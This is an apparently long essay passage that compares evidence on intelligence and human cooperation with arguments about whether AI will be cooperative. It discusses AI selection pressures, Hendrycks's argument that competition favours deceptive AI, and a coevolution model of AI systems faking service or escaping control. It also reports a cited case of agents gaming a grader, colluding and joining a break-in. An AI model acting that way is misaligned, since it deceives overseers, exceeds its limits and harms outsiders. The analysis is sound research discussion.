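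These explanations make different predictions. Foresight should increase cooperation in repeated games, but not in an anonymous game played once. Career prospects should affect crime but hardly matter in a laboratory game with a few pounds at stake. Concern for others should increase cooperation even when nobody will find out who cooperated.

### Repeated games between people with similar scores

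The most informative experiment is by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play games for money, in sessions where everyone had scored high or everyone had scored low. The researchers didn't tell participants how the groups were formed, and when they later asked about 100 participants to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

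In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 48 points each and two defectors got 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play again, so a pair played four rounds on average. When a pair finished, each player got a new partner, and play continued in this way for 45 minutes.

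The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. The rate gradually rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring sessions but remained at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring sessions.

The payoffs show how much the low-scoring groups lost. Suppose that a share *p* of the players reciprocate, for example by playing tit for tat, and the rest always defect. The average results per round are:

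```
reciprocator       = 48p + 21.75(1 − p)
constant defector  = 31.25p + 25(1 − p)
```

A reciprocator who meets a defector gets 12 in the opening round and 25 afterwards, an average of 21.75 over four rounds. Reciprocating pays better once *p*, the chance that the partner also reciprocates, exceeds about 16 per cent. Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using in their last five games. In the low-scoring sessions, 44 per cent always defected, although reciprocating would have earned them 28 per cent more. In the high-scoring sessions, fewer than 5 per cent always defected. High scorers also decided faster and so had more practice, but this explains only part of the gap. After the same number of rounds, 21 per cent of high scorers always defected, compared with 43 per cent of low scorers.

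Much of the difference came from what players did after both had cooperated. Low scorers were more likely to defect at that point, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually ended a profitable partnership. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. These lapses were fairly rare, but each one gave the partner a reason to defect, so their effects accumulated. High scorers were no more forgiving, and if anything they punished defection slightly more often.

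### Why the kind of game matters

If intelligent people were simply more cooperative, they should cooperate more in any game. Proto and colleagues tested this by changing the game.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a good agreement? | High scorers compared with low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round | Yes | Much more cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 50% chance of another round | Yes | Little difference, except in one session |
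| Stag hunt | No | No difference |
| Battle of the sexes | No | Similar earnings, but better at taking turns |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | Yes | More compromise |

In the *stag hunt*, two players get 48 points each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting hares brings a guaranteed 25. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag, and high and low scorers both soon learned to hunt it together. In the *battle of the sexes*, the players earn something only if one of them accepts the smaller prize, so the fair solution is to take turns. High scorers found this solution more often, but once a pair was taking turns, both groups kept doing so equally well. In a version with an added compromise, both players can get 48 points, but either can take 52 and leave the other with 12. Low scorers did this more often.

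The prisoner's dilemma with a 50 per cent chance of another round is the best test of motives. Pairs play only two rounds on average, and by the calculation above, reciprocating is worthwhile only if at least 38 per cent of players reciprocate. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session where it rose. People who cooperated out of kindness would have had the same reason to do so in this shorter game, so high scorers evidently cooperated when the game was likely to last long enough to make it worthwhile.

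The participants' own accounts are consistent with this. When Proto and colleagues asked them whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, mainly affected how people started. In sessions of people who scored high on it, cooperation in the first round was about 10 per cent higher than in sessions of less agreeable people. This difference had mostly disappeared by the end, and only intelligence made a large difference to whether cooperation lasted.

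In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose among low scorers as well, and the two groups' earnings converged. High scorers did not use their advantage to exploit others. Cooperation was about 14 per cent lower in the low-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, while the high-scoring sessions did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. Low scorers therefore gained from having more intelligent partners, who lost little by playing with them.

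More intelligent people may cooperate more only when players don't know each other's intelligence scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a version of the battle of the sexes with fairly equal prizes, high scorers who knew the scores tried to force the outcome they preferred. If intelligence made people more considerate, revealing the scores should not have had these effects.

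### Other groups, and games played once

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) reviewed repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The result survived several checks, but it compares universities rather than individuals, and students at selective universities may also be richer or trust one another more. It is useful mainly because it agrees with the Warwick experiment, which compared otherwise similar students at one university.

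Smaller studies of pairs also found positive correlations, but their sizes varied. In a 1974 experiment with 150 rounds, the correlation between a pair's average test score and how often both cooperated was only 0.1, which was not statistically significant. In 1999 Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found a correlation of 0.31 among twins who knew they were playing against their own twin. Twins have family reasons to cooperate, so that figure may not apply to strangers.

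If foresight explains why more intelligent people cooperate more, the difference should disappear when people play only once. About half of the people in anonymous, one-round prisoner's dilemmas cooperate, even though defecting would earn them more whatever the other player did. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that the more intelligent participants were less likely to cooperate. It attributes this to their better understanding of an artificial situation in which defecting has no later consequences.

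But the evidence from games played only once is mixed. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and others in which one player could send money to a second, who then decided how much to send back. As first movers, people with higher intelligence scores sent more, although a purely selfish player who expected others to be selfish would send nothing. As second movers, they returned more than others did to a generous partner and less to a stingy one. The higher scorers may have been better at predicting that generosity would be repaid, or they may have cared more about fairness. The results rule out the idea that intelligence always makes people more selfish when they won't play again.

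### Intelligence and kindness in personality tests

Personality questionnaires cover how people usually behave, while a game measures behaviour under one set of incentives. The largest comparison that uses only standard questionnaires is *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022), which combined 272 samples totalling 162,636 people. The table gives the correlations with intelligence for the traits closest to prosociality. A trait appears more than once where different questionnaires measure it.

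| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 109,984 |
| Honesty and humility | 0.02 | 32,165 |
| Altruism, NEO questionnaire | −0.07 | 28,635 |
| Altruism, HEXACO questionnaire | −0.01 | 29,659 |
| Compassion, BFAS questionnaire | 0.10 | 3,044 |
| Compassion, BFI-2 questionnaire | 0.01 | 1,477 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.10 for compassion, is small, with differences in intelligence accounting for 1 per cent of the variation. Women scored higher than men on agreeableness and slightly lower on the intelligence tests, which could have hidden a positive relationship. But adjusting for sex raised the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness by only about 0.02.

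Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Of Anchors & Sails*, report a much stronger correlation between compassion and general mental ability, 0.26. They agree that overall agreeableness has little connection with intelligence, because compassion and politeness, its two main parts, tend to correlate with intelligence in opposite directions. For example, politeness has a correlation of −0.12 with the ability to find patterns. They corrected their figures for measurement error, which makes them somewhat larger than those of Anglim and colleagues. They also sorted many different questionnaires into common categories, so their measure of compassion is less uniform.

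The compassion result comes from 357,568 people in only 17 samples, so one or a few very large samples probably determine it. The largest study in Stanek and Ones's database was Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students. They report in an appendix that leaving it out changed few of their results substantially, but tended to weaken those that did change. Intelligence and compassion may therefore be linked, but a correlation of 0.26 is probably too high for people in general.

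Single studies can support opposite conclusions. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* found correlations of 0.29 between intelligence and prosocial behaviour and 0.30 between intelligence and empathy among 759 people. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* found a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness. The combined results deserve more weight because they average out the peculiarities of individual samples.

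Agreeableness questionnaires measure something real, even if people may describe themselves as kinder than they are, because agreeableness predicted who started by cooperating in the Warwick games. If more intelligent people cared much more about others, they should have scored at least somewhat higher on agreeableness in a comparison of more than 100,000 people.

These results are also evidence about whether the two traits share genes. A correlation near zero suggests that selection on intelligence alone would now have little effect on agreeableness, as in the zero-covariance row of the earlier table. This isn't certain, because a genetic correlation between the traits could be masked by an opposite correlation caused by upbringing.

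### The dark triad

Perhaps intelligence makes people more manipulative instead. Psychologists have studied this using the *dark triad*, three traits that involve disregard for others. Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse with impulsive and often criminal behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people, and narcissism is a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people exploit others because they are better at getting away with it, while the "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't succeed by honest means. Across 48 samples and 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits (narcissism,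 Machiavellianism and psychopathy) ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and none was significant. The review excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, so the result applies to the general population.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), which included offenders, found much the same across 143 studies. The correlation with intelligence was −0.075 for psychopathy, 0.024 for Machiavellianism and 0.025 for narcissism. Only the correlation for psychopathy was statistically significant. The other two are each based on fewer than 3,000 people, so a weak link could have gone undetected.

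Michels also pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a much stronger correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence. Within the separate studies, it was mostly about −0.1. He suggests that each study may have included too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can itself create a correlation, so the larger analysis is the better guide. If one study's participants have higher psychopathy scores and lower intelligence than another's, combining them produces a negative correlation even if there is none within either group.

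The link between intelligence and psychopathy came from psychopathy's impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side. Superficial charm and manipulation were unrelated to intelligence. This resembles the difference between reactive and proactive aggression. More intelligent people seem slightly less inclined to impulsive harm, but no less inclined to planned harm.

### Violent crime in Sweden

Criminal records show a clearer association. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the intelligence test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 to their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Nearly all Swedish men took the test at about 18 for military service. On its nine-point scale, men with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 and men without one averaged 5.2.

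Low intelligence might not cause the violence, since a chaotic home could both lower a boy's test score and make him violent. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the association, but these are crude measures of how a boy was raised. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing.

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly intelligence is associated with violent conviction. Among full brothers, the coefficient was −0.19 when they treated the men as unrelated, and −0.10 when they compared each man with his own brother. If a man has a 6.6 per cent chance of a violent conviction, the average for this group, a man who scores one point higher on the intelligence scale would have a chance of about 4.5 per cent with a coefficient of −0.19, or about 5.4 per cent with −0.10.

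The association also weakened among half-brothers, to −0.13 if they grew up together and −0.16 if they grew up apart. Part of this weakening arises because brothers have similar scores, so random errors in the test make up more of the difference between them. Frisell and colleagues calculated that such errors alone would have reduced the coefficient for full brothers only to between −0.17 and −0.14, assuming a reasonably reliable test. Something brothers share, such as their parents' behaviour, therefore seems to explain part of the association.

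The remaining association may not be an effect of intelligence either. Full brothers share only about half their genes, so one may inherit both lower intelligence and more impulsiveness than the other, and comparing brothers can't rule this out. The records also include only convicted offenders, and less intelligent offenders may be easier to catch.

Better prospects or better self-control could explain some of the association. A man with a good job, for example, has more to lose by hitting someone. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare men with equal test scores and self-control but different prospects. A low rate of violent crime is also evidence of restraint, which people can exercise without wanting to help anyone.

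### Does thinking make people selfish?

The ability to reason and the use of it are different things. If people are generous by instinct and selfish after reflection, a clever person who thinks everything through could be less kind than one who acts on impulse. (The same question arises with AI models that write out their reasoning before choosing a move in such games.)

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed in 2012 that reflection makes people less cooperative. People who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who took longer. Since quick deciders might differ from slow ones in other ways, the researchers also told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. Those under time pressure contributed more. The researchers suggested that people learn in daily life that cooperating usually benefits them, and carry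 the habit into the laboratory, where they realize on reflection that it doesn't.

In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published the results of 21 laboratories that had repeated one of these experiments. Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. When the researchers counted only people who had obeyed the time limits, as in the original analysis, time pressure appeared to raise contributions by about 10 points. But 66 per cent of those under pressure had missed the deadline, while few of those told to wait had answered too early. Excluding people who broke the time limits therefore removed slow deciders only from the time-pressure group. If slow deciders are less generous for some other reason, their exclusion alone would produce the difference.

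Rand had meanwhile combined 67 studies that encouraged intuition or reflection in various ways. In 2016 he reported that intuition increased cooperation by about 17 per cent when cooperating could not benefit the player, and made no significant difference when it could. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much smaller overall effect. There was no detectable effect once they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion. Those six are a poor test of intuition, because telling people to follow their feelings may suggest to them that they ought to be generous.

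The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that reflection makes people selfish, and it doesn't suggest that it makes them kinder. A quick decision to cooperate isn't good evidence of kindness either. In Proto and colleagues' high-scoring sessions, players took clearly longer to defect than to cooperate. In the low-scoring sessions, where cooperation was less common, the difference was small and not significant. Cooperation had probably become a habit for the high scorers because it had paid well in earlier rounds.

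## Which of these causes have a counterpart in AI training

Some people conclude from human evolution that intelligence brings kindness with it, and so expect very capable AI to be cooperative. Their argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence and prosociality rose together in humans.
2. Something about intelligence itself caused prosociality to rise.
3. AI systems share this feature of intelligence.

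The first premise is roughly true of helping and teaching, which people were probably already doing while their brains were growing. It is doubtful for low reactive aggression, since brains had almost reached their present size before faces became more lightly built.

The second premise is weaker. Larger brains probably gave people more self-control, and language let them conspire against bullies, but both abilities can also help someone commit murder. In Wrangham's theory, tempers became milder because other people killed the violent men, and a tyrant's intelligence did not make him gentle. People with higher intelligence scores today cooperate more in games with many rounds, where cooperation benefits them, but they are no more agreeable than anyone else.

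The third premise seems true of foresight. A capable AI system can work out that it will lose more later than it gains by cheating a partner now. But foresight favours cooperation only with those who can reward or punish, and humans have shown little restraint towards animals that can do neither. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem": the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent, and ours could come to depend on AI. Even if capable AI systems cooperated with one another as humans do, they might not treat people well.

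Even if AI lacks the causes that made humans cooperative, it also doesn't follow that AI won't be cooperative, because different causes can have the same effect. Belyaev's foxes became tame within decades without language, conspiracies or shared childcare, because he chose the parents for tameness. Someone arguing that AI won't be cooperative would also have to show that nothing in AI training can select for cooperativeness as Belyaev selected for tameness.

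### Empathy and the wish for approval

*Human Values Are Contingent*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes human kindness as a lucky accident. Our ancestors needed to predict which members of their group were friends and which might betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own similar brain as a template, so evolution produced a way of imagining oneself in another's place. This imagining is not completely separate from a person's own feelings, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe.

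Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts an AI model's parameters during training, can't use this shortcut. The model doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn from scratch what people are like and can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own toe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a robot arm. Human arms are soft and full of blood because evolution could easily build them that way, but a metal arm works without soft tissue or blood. By the same reasoning, an AI could predict people very well without sympathising with them.

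Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that kindness towards everyone is uncommon even among evolved species, and would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. For example, aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved precise instincts about kinship, and feel differently about relatives who share 50 per cent of their genes than about those who share 12.5 per cent.

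Their account of empathy is plausible, though they call it a guess and expect the real story to be more complicated. If it is right, AI won't acquire sympathy in the way humans did. But the robot arm also shows a weakness in the argument. It can lift things without working like a human arm, and AI might similarly acquire something like sympathy from another source. Human text is the obvious candidate. To predict the next word in a letter of condolence, a model has to learn how a sympathetic person writes. It also has to learn how swindlers write, so pretraining alone doesn't determine which of them it will resemble.

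In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes proposes, more specifically, that the human brain contains what he calls "Approval Reward". We feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. Imagining what absent friends would think has the same effect. This would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. It would also explain how an 18-year-old can study chemistry to become a doctor 15 years later, since real or imagined approval makes each step pleasant now.

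He argues that an ordinary reward would not reproduce this in a machine. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule, the robot learns to want people to notice it following rules and has no objection to deceiving them. Approval Reward differs because the human brain also responds to its own thoughts and plans, which other people can't see.

Language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. Byrnes takes no position on whether this will last as the models become more capable. Agents trained purely by reinforcement learning would lack it unless programmers put it there, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Developers train today's leading systems on human text and then use reinforcement learning on tasks, so it matters a great deal how much of the imitated concern for approval survives the reinforcement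 learning. Byrnes expects ruthless AI, but partly because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and that doubt becomes less reliable the faster they improve.

### Contraception and the sharp left turn

Another pessimistic argument is that natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception. If selection for one thing produced minds that want something else, AI training might do the same. Some researchers also expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the training that made it safe stops working. They point out that human abilities similarly grew faster than biological evolution could keep up with.

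Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the sudden rise of humans resulted from a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. By his rough estimate, a human brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the population's genes once. When people began to pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one long training run, so AI has no comparable waste to overcome.

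Pope also rejects the usual reading of contraception. People who live in cities today learned their desires in the modern world, not on the savannah. Their brains are similar to those of ancient humans, but their experiences are different. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern humans as separate training runs, so their differences can't show what happens when a trained AI meets a new situation.

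Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the comparison with evolution but finds it encouraging. He measures success by how many copies of its genes a species has, and estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. He concludes that evolution adapted the brain's protections against harmful goals "in tandem with our new mental capabilities".

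Readers of Cannell's post objected that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. One described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but makes every member of the species reproduce less. Such a gene would spread to the whole species even if the species then died out. The objection is correct, so a large human population doesn't prove that human minds pursue what selection favoured. Cannell can still reply that intelligence has not driven humans extinct.

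But neither side measures cooperativeness, since a population that constantly attacked its neighbours could also leave many descendants. Cannell gives no dates for the protections he has in mind, and the fossils don't show tolerance increasing in step with brain size. If, as Pope argues, AI training is too different from evolution for human history to be a warning, optimists can't take reassurance from that history either.

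### The human causes and their nearest counterparts

| Cause in humans | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Policing by near-equals | Developers retrain, restrict or withdraw a model that misbehaves | Developers have far more power over a model than neighbours had over a tyrant, but may lose it |
| Repeated dealings | Training tasks in which the same agents meet many times | Cooperation pays only if developers include such tasks and score the long-run result |
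| Shared childcare | None, though training for helpfulness may have a similar effect | AI has no young to feed, so developers have to reward help directly |
| Cultural learning | Pretraining on human text | A model can learn from people who would not tolerate it |
| Rivalry between groups | Competition between companies and between countries | A company can win even if its models harm outsiders |

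Cultural learning has the closest counterpart, because pretraining exposes a model to centuries of laws, apologies and arguments about fairness. But in humans, learning a craft also required experts and novices to tolerate each other. A model can learn toolmaking from a book even if its author hates machines, so it can acquire human knowledge without that tolerance. Yudkowsky and Soares add that culture shaped human values by acting on a particular kind of brain, so developers can't expect good results from simply raising an AI like a child.

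Training for helpfulness selects for prosociality towards users much more directly than anything in human evolution did. In the breeder's equation, this is direct selection, so prosociality can increase even if it doesn't covary with capability. But the people or models rating the answers can only judge what they see, and may favour answers that merely look helpful.

Reinforcement learning on tasks could increase or reduce cooperativeness. If a scoring procedure checks only whether a program passes its tests, honest work and an undetected trick earn the same reward. If several agents share one score, training rewards them for cooperating with one another, which may include deceiving whoever does the scoring. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a recent case in which agents coordinated with one another at the expense of both their developers and outsiders.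 During a test at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into working out how the grading system operated and trying to deceive or alter it. About 700 of these agents joined a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

Repeated dealings affect AI companies more than their models. A company that wants customers to return has a good reason to make its model treat them well. The model usually gains nothing when a customer returns, unless its training rewards that.

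### Breeding and market competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will make AI selfish. As Boudry and Friederich explain, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI models differ, companies copy some more than others, and new models keep features of old ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals, and thinks these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Altruism evolves among relatives or through reciprocity, and he doubts that either will protect people from AI systems superior to them in every way.

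Boudry and Friederich object that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, and this selection produces meek dogs. The important difference is who controls reproduction. At present people decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw, so AI is domesticated in the same sense as dogs. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. If AI systems started to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing in this way could become selfish and very dangerous.

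It is unclear whether companies in a race still select AI systems as a careful breeder would. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers want to survive, regulators set standards, and an airline with a bad safety record loses business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

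Airline passengers choose the airline and are also the people who die if its plane crashes, but a company that buys an AI agent to negotiate contracts may be pleased if the agent deceives the other side. Market competition therefore favours cooperation with paying customers much more reliably than cooperation with people in general. Human coalitions had a similar bias towards their own members. Liability laws and regulation could give AI companies a reason to care about people who aren't their customers.

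AI systems may also understand how developers are selecting them, which the foxes could not. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system would hide its selfishness, but say this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection is a fair reply to the claim that natural selection will gradually make AI selfish. It is less reassuring about deception in general, because a system that has learned to seek high scores could have a reason to cheat without a long history of selection for selfishness.

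### Policing an agent that is stronger than its neighbours

In Wrangham's account, a few ordinary men could kill the strongest man in the camp because he had to sleep. People currently have far more power over an AI model. They can shut down the copies they control, and they can retrain the model directly instead of waiting for it to leave fewer descendants. But they have to notice the misbehaviour, control the computers the model runs on and be willing to give up the profits from it.

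If an AI system could run on computers that nobody else controlled, or persuade enough people to defend it, this kind of policing would stop working, even if the system understood the threat of punishment. Human evolution provides no example of a coalition making an agent cooperative without being able to hurt it. In Wrangham's theory, men whom nobody could overpower were the problem, and cooperation became possible once language changed the balance of power.

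AI systems might police one another, but a coalition protects its members, which may not include people. Copies of one model also have more in common than the violent brothers that Kimbrough and colleagues imagined forming their own coalition. Having differently trained models watch each other would reduce this risk, as long as they didn't learn to collude.

Researchers have only recently begun to discuss such questions with anthropologists. The Leakey Foundation's *AI x Evolution* describes a series of meetings between AI developers and evolutionary scientists, run by an organisation that funds research on human origins. Wrangham and Robert Boyd spoke at a dinner in San Francisco in 2026. According to *AI, Pinocchio, and the Evolution of Conscience*, a guest's account of the evening, neither knew much about current AI systems, and most of the AI people had never thought seriously about human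 evolution. (ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* announces another such meeting, at Harvard in October 2026, which treated AI as a possible major evolutionary transition like the origin of language.)

In the guest's account, Wrangham emphasised punishment by coalitions and Boyd emphasised culture, but both thought fear of ostracism and violence was central to the origin of conscience. In Boyd's theory, however, people come to care about rules they first obeyed out of fear. The difference between caring about a rule and fearing punishment resembles the one Byrnes sees between taking pride in following a rule and wanting others to notice. This difference would be crucial if an AI became too powerful to punish. An AI that cared about a rule might keep following it, whereas one that had only feared punishment would have no reason to.

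The same account describes Gillian Hadfield's proposal that developers train AI to respond to society's "normative infrastructure" instead of just individual preferences. For example, a landlord might ask an AI system to reject tenants of a certain religion. A system that followed only the landlord's preferences would comply, but one that responded to shared norms would refuse. Hadfield's approach could therefore protect the outsiders whom market competition neglects. Developers would still have to make AI systems act on norms when nobody can enforce them, since a system can learn a rule perfectly and still not follow it.

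### Lo and Zhao's coevolution model

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of when selection would favour AI behaviour that benefits people, without assuming that AI systems care about anyone. A lineage is a set of AI copies that share a policy, such as one family of AI models, and a generation is one cycle of training and release. An "aligned" copy uses a share *c* of its resources to provide a service to people, while a "self-directed" copy uses all of its resources to make more copies.

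In each generation, all copies fail at once with probability *p*, for example because of a fault in shared software, and then need someone to restore them. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people favour good behaviour. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its own copies.

Selection favours the lineage with the highest growth over many generations. Growth multiplies, so one near-total loss can cancel a long period of gains, and being useful to people is a form of insurance. In the simplest case, people restore only aligned copies and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share *f* of the copies is aligned, growth is proportional to *f* after a failure and to 1 − *cf* in a normal generation. The average logarithm of growth, leaving out constants, is

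```
p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − c f)
```

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures happen in 5 per cent of generations and the service uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, half the copies should be aligned. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure, while one with only aligned copies grows more slowly than it could.

In general, the share that selection favours is

```
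f = p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h] / (2s − 1)
```

Here *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. The formula applies when *s* is above 0.5, and a negative result means that no copies are aligned. With the same 5 and 10 per cent as before, it gives:

| People's accuracy (*s*) | Lineage's relative ability to restore itself (*h*) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
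| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0% |

If people restore aligned and self-directed copies equally, alignment disappears, even if aligned copies make humanity much richer, because self-directed lineages benefit from that wealth without contributing to it. People can also give aligned copies extra resources in normal generations. Selection favours full alignment if these extra resources, multiplied by 2*s* − 1, at least equal the resources used by the service. This condition resembles the one that explained helping among wild turkeys, with people's accuracy in place of the brothers' relatedness.

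Both accuracy and dependence could decline. Lineages may devote resources to restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can't repair them all. Checking how AI systems behave also takes effort but benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. Men who wanted a tyrant dead had the same problem when they hoped someone else would attack him.

Lo and Zhao also analyse punishment. Evaluators reduce the number of copies a system can make if they judge it to be self-directed, and they are wrong 10 per cent of the time. If honest service reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent, honest systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a lighter penalty, openly selfish systems grow faster. With a penalty of 90 per cent, mistaken judgements leave honest systems with 82 per cent of their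 growth, compared with 85 per cent for fakers. In humans, executions on doubtful evidence could similarly have favoured people who were good at looking harmless.

Selection can also favour some alignment, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of parameter values from illustrative ranges, only 2.4 per cent produced enough alignment to prevent this. The figure rose to 99.7 per cent when they made four of the ranges more favourable. Nobody knows realistic values for the parameters, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival. For example, there is no record of a failure that destroyed every copy of an AI system and after which nobody restored it.

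The model also assumes that copies act independently and don't plan ahead. If all copies of a lineage act together, they can't spread their risk by behaving differently from one another, and selection favours either full alignment or none. A more basic limitation is that behaviour in the model changes only because some lineages grow faster than others, whereas today's developers can change an AI system's behaviour directly by training it. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about AI systems that have escaped human control than for predicting what developers will produce now.

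### Whether the speed of AI progress matters

Wrangham's proposed selection against aggression lasted about 300,000 years. AI abilities change much faster. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI task horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A task horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

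The contrast is of limited use because one figure describes a change in temperament and the other a change in ability. The more important question is whether cooperativeness can keep up with ability in the same system. Slow evolution didn't ensure this in humans, whose brains had evolved to nearly their full size before the proposed selection against aggression began.

Making AI cooperative doesn't have to take thousands of generations, because alignment training can change a model's behaviour before its release, and developers can train the next model differently. This is more like teaching a child manners than breeding a milder population. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime a better comparison than evolution, though he adds that it is very easy to be a better comparison than evolution. Developers can stop a training run and change it when a model learns the wrong thing, but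 evolution has no way to correct what a person learns during their life.

Speed still matters because people need time to find out whether the training worked. If a flaw in a training method goes unnoticed for a year, then at METR's rate models will by then be completing tasks ten times as long as those developers designed the method for. Courts and regulators usually take longer than a year to respond. Early human groups had many generations to adjust their customs to slowly changing abilities.

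Fast turnover can also make cooperativeness disappear quickly. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations now pass in one human generation. In one of their examples, people have stopped controlling which systems multiply and no longer favour aligned ones. If being aligned uses 5 per cent of a system's resources, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls by about 92 per cent in 50 AI generations. Developers could prevent this by retraining each new model, but only while they still decide which systems to copy.

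## Whether more capable AI models cooperate more with each other

If intelligence by itself made agents cooperative, stronger AI models should cooperate more with other models than weaker ones do. This is much easier to test in AI models than in humans, because researchers can run the same game hundreds of times with different models, or with one model before and after it has reasoned about its move.

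### Reasoning and generosity

Developers train *reasoning models* to write out many intermediate steps before answering, which makes them much better at mathematics and planning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning this way also makes models more cooperative. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game. Each player either kept 100 points or put them all into a common pot, which was then doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away, but in only 33 when prompted to write out 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

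Li and Shirado then compared how models from five developers behaved with and without reasoning. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated or punished, first without reasoning and then with it. In the punishment game, the model sees one player take points from another and can give up 6 of its own points to take 30 from the offender.

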